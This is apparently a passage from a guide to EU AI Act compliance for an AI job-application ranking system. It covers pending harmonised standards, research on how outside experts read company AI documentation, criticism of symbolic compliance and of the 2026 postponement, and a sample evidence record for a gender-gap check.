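| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
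| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The data sheet also lists a European draft on measuring accuracy, but the draft covers computer vision and would not help a vendor whose model ranks applications.

If the vendor follows EN 18286, authorities must presume that its quality management meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption doesn't cover the accuracy or fairness of the ranking model, or the employer's own duties as a deployer. The vendor can instead show compliance in another way, but it must then explain its solution in the technical documentation.

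If standards are missing or incomplete, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which CMS describes as legally binding technical rules. Providers must follow them or show that their own solution protects people at least as well. These rules create the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

Who writes the standards is also controversial, because technical choices about bias or oversight affect people's rights. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make their development more transparent. Cost is another obstacle for small organisations. The German standards body DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft *AI Risk Management* (2026).

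### What outside experts see in company documentation

The lawyers, regulators and campaigners who read company documents have different goals from the people who write them. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 of these outside readers between July and October 2023, of whom 13 worked in civil society and six in law or regulation.

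Each session lasted an hour. Participants first wrote down what they would want an ideal document to tell them about an AI system. They then chose a real type of document, such as Google's model cards, Microsoft's transparency notes or Meta's system cards, and commented aloud while reading a completed example. Finally, they discussed hypothetical ways to make companies more accountable. They valued the documents but saw four barriers to using them to protect people:

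- **Affected people come second.** The documents covered data and accuracy but said little about harm in actual use. As one researcher put it, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."
- **Companies show their best models.** Participants suspected that companies published documents for well-developed, low-risk models and kept quiet about those that most needed criticism. Company lawyers may also fear that describing a harm creates liability.
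- **Transparency replaces action.** A company can list serious limitations and sell the product anyway. One participant worried that readers stop caring about a harm once they see it documented.
- **Responsibility moves to users.** Some documents told customers to make sensible choices when they could have explained the company's own choices and their effects.

Participants wanted to know who had framed the problem, which policy choices lay behind technical decisions, and how much the people who labelled the data were paid. They also wanted to see documents before a model was finished, while their comments could still change it.

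These are the participants' perceptions, and the study did not check how companies select models to document. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States and one was in the EU. The researchers worked at Microsoft during the study, and some people refused to take part for that reason, so the sample may be friendlier to industry than the field as a whole, which makes the participants' criticism more striking.

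The AI Act requires vendors to document every high-risk system, including those that reflect badly on them. It does less to inform the people those systems affect. Vendors provide the Annex IV documentation to authorities, and a job applicant whom a ranking model placed last has no general right to read it. The employer could give applicants a one-page notice that explains what the model ranks, how recruiters use the result, and whom to contact about a mistake.

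### Abstract rules, private standards and paperwork

Companies complain that the EU AI Act's rules are too abstract to guide how they build systems. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Companies broadly supported the Act's aims but struggled to classify systems, divide responsibilities and meet documentation duties. Their responses appeared to range from vague compliance to calculated non-compliance. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have given industry's concerns more prominence.

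The complaint that the EU AI Act is vague is fair for terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, which an engineer can't turn into tests without making a decision that the law has left open. It is less convincing for logging or Annex IV, where the Act is fairly specific. Some vagueness is also unavoidable, because one accuracy figure could hardly suit both a hiring model and a medical device.

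When rules leave details open, companies decide them. One lawyer told Kawakami and colleagues that documentation helps to "head off stronger regulation", because a company can point to the standards it already has. Companies know their products best, and without their tools regulators would have fewer methods to adopt. The danger is that a company chooses the measure, sets the limit, runs the test and announces that it passed. The employer can reduce this danger by setting its own limit before it sees the vendor's results.

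The most serious criticism is that paperwork can take the place of change, which sociologists call symbolic compliance. Lauren Edelman found this pattern in American employers' personnel procedures. When courts accept such procedures as compliance with a broad goal like equal opportunity, regulated organisations help decide what the law means.

AI documentation seems vulnerable to the same process. A participant in the Kawakami study believed that companies had released powerful systems with thin documentation that got "the boxes checked". Still, removing the paperwork would make it harder to catch these companies. The Canadian immigration department's published analysis helped lawyers learn which factors affected applicants, although it wasn't designed for a court case.

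The practical test is whether a bad result would have changed anything. The employer's file meets this test if it shows that recruiters resumed reading every application while the age comparison was pending. If recruiters still stop at application 928, a signed form stating that "human oversight is in place" is not enough.

### Critics of the delay

The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for hiring systems by 16 months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment mostly cosmetic. On this view, the delay does not fix the rules, and companies will face the same problems in December 2027.

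By contrast, civil society groups in the 2025 study by Hacker and colleagues warned against diluting the Act or reopening its provisions. During the postponement, people affected by the systems will lack the protection of the high-risk duties, though the GDPR and discrimination law still apply. At 4,000 applications a year, that includes about 5,300 people applying to the employer.

Both criticisms have some merit. Postponement makes sense for duties that depend heavily on missing standards, such as those for measuring bias. But companies can already tell applicants about the model, keep logs and give recruiters the authority to overrule it, so postponing those duties is harder to defend.

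The extra time may also be too short. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the consultation on the quality management standard in late October 2025, and the Official Journal cited the standard just under a year later. In Germany, the consultation on the risk management draft opened on 11 September 2026. If that standard takes equally long, the Official Journal would cite it around the end of August 2027, about three months before the duties begin. One standard is a weak basis for a forecast, but the vendor would be unwise to wait for the final text before starting work.

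### The employer's evidence file

The employer can start its own file with a one-page record for each important result. For the comparison of women and men, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did women have less chance than men of having their applications read? |
| System and version | Ranking model, with the vendor's version number for each ranking |
| Data | All 4,000 applications from last year; 928 read |
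| Limits for investigation | Ratio below 0.80, or a gap above two standard errors |
| Result | 25% of men and 20.5% of women advanced; ratio 0.82; gap of 3.3 standard errors |
| What remains unknown | Whether the gap persists within each type of post and among equally qualified people |
| Legal relevance | Possible evidence of indirect discrimination; also relevant to the DPIA |
| Decision | Keep the ranking off; compare results by type of post, then hold a blind review if the gap remains |
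| Responsible | HR analyst for the figures, head of recruitment for the follow-up; both sign and date the record |

The record gives an authority or court enough to check the calculation and see whether the employer acted on the result, but it isn't a claim that the model is fair. The employer should keep the underlying data with the record and add later results without deleting the first.
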